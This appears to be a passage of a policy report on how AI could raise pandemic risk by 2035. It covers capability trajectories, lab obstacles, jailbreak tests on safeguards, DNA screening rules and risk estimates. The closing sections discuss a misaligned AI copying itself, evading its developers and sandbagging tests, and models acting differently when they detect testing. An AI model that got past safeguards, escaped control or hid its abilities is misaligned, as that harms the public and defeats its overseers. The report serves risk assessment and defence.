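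If progress slows, models in 2030 would give more accurate advice than those of 2026 but still depend on a person to choose what to try next. Novices would get the right DNA pieces and materials more often, which could raise their success at tasks like molecular cloning, but they would still struggle when something unfamiliar went wrong. Experts would save a lot of time but gain few new abilities. The mixed biology results for GPT-6.2 Astra and models' poor performance on METR's judgement tasks fit this trajectory, but the Astra results cover only one release. The evidence would be better if successive models from several developers failed to improve on new, private biology tests. It would be stronger still if a repeat of the Active Site trial with models from 2027 or 2028 again found little benefit, this time with enough participants to rule out a moderate one.

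If progress continues at a steady pace, models would get nearly every VCT question right by about 2030, and some would probably cross CB-2 before then. They could plan projects lasting weeks or months, operate most biological software and do the work of a specialist in many fields, while people did the laboratory work and caught occasional serious errors. Novices' results would depend on whether better advice improves their practical work. The virology scores since late 2024 fit this trajectory best, and it is the most reasonable default, though only weakly supported. It would become more likely if each repeat of a wet-lab trial found a larger gain than the last, or if experts began to rate models close to 4, the level of a world-leading specialist, on the scale where biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2.

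Faster progress would come mainly from AI systems automating AI research. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself probably accounted for most of the increase. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. If progress continued at twice the earlier rate, the four years to the end of 2030 would bring eight years' worth of progress. Models might then propose new research directions, design the experiments and run them in an automated laboratory with little human help. That could meet the part of OpenAI's Critical threshold that covers completing the whole process without people.

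Automated AI research would not make cells grow faster, so progress in biology could lag well behind progress in software even on this trajectory. OpenAI has begun testing for the abilities that would matter most. In one test, GPT-6.2 Astra had to carry out several weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms and recover from mistakes without further instructions. According to Turner, OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be concerning. Another test checks whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support, using 21 unpublished results. The clearest sign of the faster trajectory would be a model completing work like the simulated project in a real laboratory, on unsolved problems.

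## From capability to pandemic: obstacles, safeguards and the odds to 2035

Even on the fastest of these trajectories, a model's output is text and computer files. In her interview with RAND, Guerra called getting information out of a model one small step on a long path. An attacker must still obtain materials, make and test the agent, and release it. The agent must then spread faster than health services can respond. AI progress by 2035 could remove some of these obstacles but would barely affect others.

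### The physical obstacles

Lack of laboratory skill is the obstacle most likely to shrink. Wrong advice seems to have caused many of the failures in the Active Site trial, and models will probably give better advice well before 2035. But part of the skill is manual, and only machines that do the work themselves could remove the need for it.

A model can help someone choose equipment and materials, but a seller still has to agree to sell them. Cheaper DNA synthesis would make this step easier even if AI stopped improving, and rules on sellers could make it harder again. How hard it is in 2035 depends more on governments and suppliers than on models.

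An attacker also needs to know whether the agent works. Someone copying a known pathogen can rely on existing science, but a new one would have to be tested. The *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, a spring 2026 review by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, reported that AI models trained on biological data were still unreliable at predicting the effects of viral mutations, especially for cases unlike their training data. Better predictions could greatly reduce the testing needed by 2035, but they probably won't eliminate it, because the data for training such models also come from experiments.

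Neither laboratory skill nor AI can guarantee that a released pathogen will spread, because that depends on the pathogen, how many people are already immune and how people behave. Righetti put the chance that a release becomes an epidemic at one in five. AI could raise that chance by 2035 if it helped attackers choose or design a more contagious pathogen.

AI progress might strengthen the last obstacle, the public health response. The Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* calls for the US to invest in AI for disease surveillance, diagnostics, vaccines and treatments. Scientists designed COVID-19 vaccines within weeks in early 2020, but trials and manufacturing took most of the year. A much faster response by 2035 would therefore require factories and trial networks as well as better models.

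### Automated and remote laboratories

Automation could replace manual skill with instructions that a computer sends to a machine. In one project, OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks to make proteins more cheaply without living cells. According to NTI, the model designed and ran 36,000 experiments, with the results of each round guiding the next.

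The project is good evidence that a model can improve a process when machines already carry out every step and measure the result. It is much weaker evidence about work with living cells, which grow slowly and die easily. Making a virus also involves several very different tasks, and experts told NTI that cloud laboratories, which run experiments for customers over the internet, could automate particular workflows but not switch between tasks as a human researcher does.

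NTI expects a bigger change within two to five years, or roughly 2028 to 2031, when systems could design molecules, test them and retrain on the results in a continuous cycle. This might eliminate the need for wet-lab expertise. But NTI also says laboratory automation has so far progressed more slowly than some people expected.

An attacker would still need access to such a laboratory. A cloud laboratory can check its customers and refuse a job, so an attacker using one would have to get past the company's checks instead of needing manual skill. An attacker who owned the machines would avoid those checks but would need a lot of money. By 2035, automation could plausibly give states and rich groups a way to do most of the work without manual skill. For individuals, much would depend on how carefully cloud laboratories screen their customers.

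### Safeguards on closed and open-weight models

AISI tests safeguards by having experts pose as attackers. On one system, its testers needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, using an attack that was already public. On another, released six months later, they needed more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and succeeded with a new attack. AISI expects a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack.

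This is a large improvement between two systems, but it doesn't establish an industry-wide trend. AISI found that basic jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, and that capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. The developer's effort seemed to matter most. AISI also found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, and the answers it then got were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

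Seven hours is short compared with the weeks or months of laboratory work that would follow. Safeguards are therefore unlikely to stop a skilled and persistent attacker, although they could stop many others. They also give a developer the chance to notice repeated attempts, close the account and fix the weakness. AISI's times measure only how long it takes to get an answer, not whether a novice could use the answer.

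Limiting access to approved users can fail too. NTI cites reports that unauthorised people were using Claude Mythos Preview within days of Anthropic's announcement that only vetted partners would have it.

Open-weight models lack even these barriers, because anyone running one can remove its refusals and switch off any monitoring. AISI reports early evidence that leaving harmful data out of training can keep a model from learning dangerous skills while preserving useful ones, but it is unclear how well this works in practice. Guerra said researchers may never develop safeguards that users can't remove.

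AISI argues that strong safeguards on the best closed models can still give defenders time. It calls the period between when defenders learn of a dangerous ability and when attackers can use it an "adaptation buffer". If open-weight models are only four to eight months behind, the buffer is short. By comparison, the new US rules on synthetic DNA will take about 11 months just to come fully into force.

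### The new rules on synthetic DNA

The White House issued those rules on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone with federal funding for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen orders for dangerous sequences, verify their customers and report suspicious requests. The machines must refuse jobs that an approved screening system has not authorised. NIST, the US standards agency, will test the screening systems. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

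The biggest gap is that the policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and an attacker is unlikely to need a federal grant. Suppliers that serve both federally and privately funded customers may decide to screen everyone, but those with only privately funded customers have little reason to pay for screening. NTI wants Congress to combine two pending bills into a law that covers every supplier.

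*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of an article in *Science*, describes US specialists' reactions to new US rules on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but was unsure whether NIST would get enough money to do the work. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy applies only in the US, leaves out machines already in use and does not close other routes to a dangerous pathogen.

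Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that even if only the US requires screening, foreign suppliers may adopt it to keep their access to the US market, without any international treaty. The UK, the EU and New Zealand also have their own screening efforts.

Sentinel Bio, which funds work on DNA screening, aims for more than 80% of companies selling synthetic DNA or the machines that make it to screen both orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Even if it meets that goal, up to a fifth of companies could still fail to do so, so it also aims to keep attackers from finding out which ones.

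AI could also make screening less effective. Many systems check for similarity to known dangerous sequences, and analysts cited by NTI warn that these systems could miss an AI design that works but doesn't resemble any of them. Screening by likely function might catch such designs, but it requires biological predictions that models still make badly. By 2035, screening could make materials much harder for individuals to get, as long as the law covers private buyers and screening methods keep up with AI design.

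### Layers of defence

RAND (2026) recommends combining nine measures, because an attacker may get past any one of them. Three would restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, and one would expand screening of materials and customers. Two would detect misuse by monitoring how people use models and by sharing warnings between companies and governments. The other three are meant to deter attacks through early warning, tracing an attack to its source and responding quickly to outbreaks.

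The benefit of adding barriers depends on whether the same attackers get past all of them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that nine in ten attackers have a 10% chance of passing any one barrier, while the tenth is skilled and well funded and has a 90% chance. On average, 18% pass each barrier. About 7% would pass all three of three such barriers, nearly all of them from the skilled tenth, whereas multiplying the averages together would give only 0.6%. The example supports RAND's argument that restricting access is not enough against capable attackers.

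RAND warns that some of the measures will take years to build and that several will work less well if the US acts alone. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Guerra said that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". If she is right, there is still time to build some of the slower defences before that happens.

In October 2026 the UK announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit that will first work on detecting outbreaks earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. The government promised £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic committed up to £200 million, according to the announcement reprinted in the St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. The companies' share is mainly computing, model credits, model access and technical support. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, reports a separate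 65 million for countermeasures against pathogens.

This work could save lives whether an epidemic was natural, accidental or deliberate, and it would still help even if an attacker had used an open-weight model. But the lab is new and has no results yet, and model credits can't fund vaccine factories.

### The odds to 2030 and 2035

A small yearly risk adds up over time. If the chance of an epidemic is p every year, the chance of at least one in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to three yearly probabilities of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, all from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

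| Yearly risk | The experts' assumption | 2027 to 2030 | 2027 to 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | None (baseline) | 1.2% | 2.7% |
| 1.5% | AI matches the top virology team on a written test | 5.9% | 12.7% |
| 0.4% | AI lets half of non-experts make influenza, but strong safeguards are in place | 1.6% | 3.5% |

These odds include epidemics in which AI played no part. The later survey suggests that the 1.5% was probably too high for the models of 2025. Its final median of 0.2%, for a slightly broader set of events, would give 0.8% by 2030 and 1.8% by 2035.

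The 0.4% is an estimate of what the yearly risk might be under policies much stronger than those in place in late 2026. It can't be used to judge how far safeguards would reduce the 1.5%, because it comes from a different scenario. In that scenario, AI's help with influenza had raised the yearly risk to 1.25%, and the safeguards removed about nine-tenths of the increase over the baseline. The experts assumed that the law kept frontier models closed, developers protected them against jailbreaks, and major economies required DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers. In late 2026, open-weight models are close to the frontier, jailbreak protection is uneven, and the US rules leave out private buyers.

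The experts gave forecasts only for 2028, so the table applies the same risk to every other year. This ignores changes in models, safeguards or the number of people who try. For example, if the annual risk rose evenly from 0.3% in 2027 to 1.5% in 2035, the total would be 2.1% by 2030 and 7.8% by 2035. If the annual risk were 1.5% until 2030 and better safeguards then cut it to 0.4%, the total would be 5.9% by 2030 and 7.7% by 2035. The totals by 2035 are almost the same, even though the annual risk in 2035 is 1.5% in the first case and 0.4% in the second.

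The formula also treats the years as independent. A deliberate epidemic in 2029 could lead governments to restrict models and materials, or it could inspire imitators, and either would change the risk in 2030.

### From 100,000 deaths to 1% of humanity

One percent of humanity is about 80 million people, 800 times the survey's threshold. In an October podcast, RAND (2026) described its worst cases as at least ten times the scale of COVID-19, which has caused about 7 million confirmed deaths. Ten times that is 70 million, a little under 1% of humanity. The natural influenza pandemic of 1918 killed a larger share, an estimated 50 to 100 million of fewer than 2 billion people.

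Nobody knows how much less likely an epidemic becomes as the death toll rises. If a toll 100 times higher is 100 times less likely, one in 800 epidemics that pass 100,000 deaths will reach 80 million. If a toll 100 times higher is only 10 times less likely, about one in 28 will. Applied to the 12.7% in the table, the first assumption gives about a 0.02% chance of an epidemic that large by 2035, and the second gives about 0.45%. Righetti's range for deaths per epidemic ends at 10 million, so it doesn't cover a toll of 80 million.

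Forecasters have not resolved the question either. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert put the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2030 at 1.22%. The baseline in the table is almost the same, 1.2%, but for an epidemic with only 100,000 deaths and over about half as many years. Both figures could be about right only if a large share of epidemics that passed 100,000 deaths went on to kill tens of millions.

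Guerra said history's worst pandemics came from diseases that spread easily, killed many but not all of those infected, and were new to people's immune systems. The trials of AI models measured none of these properties, because novices worked with harmless materials and experts wrote plans that nobody carried out. A perfect score on every current biology test would therefore not show whether a pandemic that kills 80 million people had become more likely.

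The death toll also depends on early detection, vaccines and working hospitals, which could keep an outbreak that has killed 100,000 people from killing tens of millions. Tests of a model's biological knowledge can't measure those defences.

### A person, a state or an AI

The evaluations are most informative about people who get help from a model, and these people are also the easiest to stop. RAND found that limits on information and materials might thwart individuals with few resources, according to its key findings as republished in Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*.

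A state or a well-funded group with its own experts might get past those limits. It has less need for basic instruction, so a model would mainly save time, fill gaps between specialities or help with something new. Anthropic's trials with biologists and its CB-2 assessments are relevant here, but they are small and cover only plans and computer designs. RAND suggests that deterring such attackers may require making an attack seem risky and unlikely to achieve its purpose. A model evaluation can't measure how a government weighs those risks, including the chance that an epidemic would spread to its own people.

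A misaligned AI, one pursuing goals its developers did not intend, might also cause a pandemic for its own purposes. Uplift trials provide little evidence about this risk because they measure how much a model helps a person. The survey's question about human-caused epidemics and Righetti's model of lone attackers don't clearly cover it, so the table may leave it out.

Besides knowing biology, such an AI would have to keep running without its developer's permission, obtain money and computing power, and stay undetected for months. It would also need people or automated laboratories to do the physical work, and would have to supply the scientific judgement that models still often get from their users.

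AISI has tested some of the abilities an AI would need to copy itself to other computers. On 11 simplified tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were best at obtaining money and computing power and worse at copying themselves and keeping their access. AISI judged in 2025 that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, but models have since become much better at long software tasks.

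An AI with its own goals could also deliberately do badly on the biology tests, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI found that models could do this when told to. It searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests and found no model reasoning openly about underperforming on purpose, although a few detected that they were being tested and behaved differently. If a model successfully hid its abilities, a low score could no longer rule out danger from any of the three.
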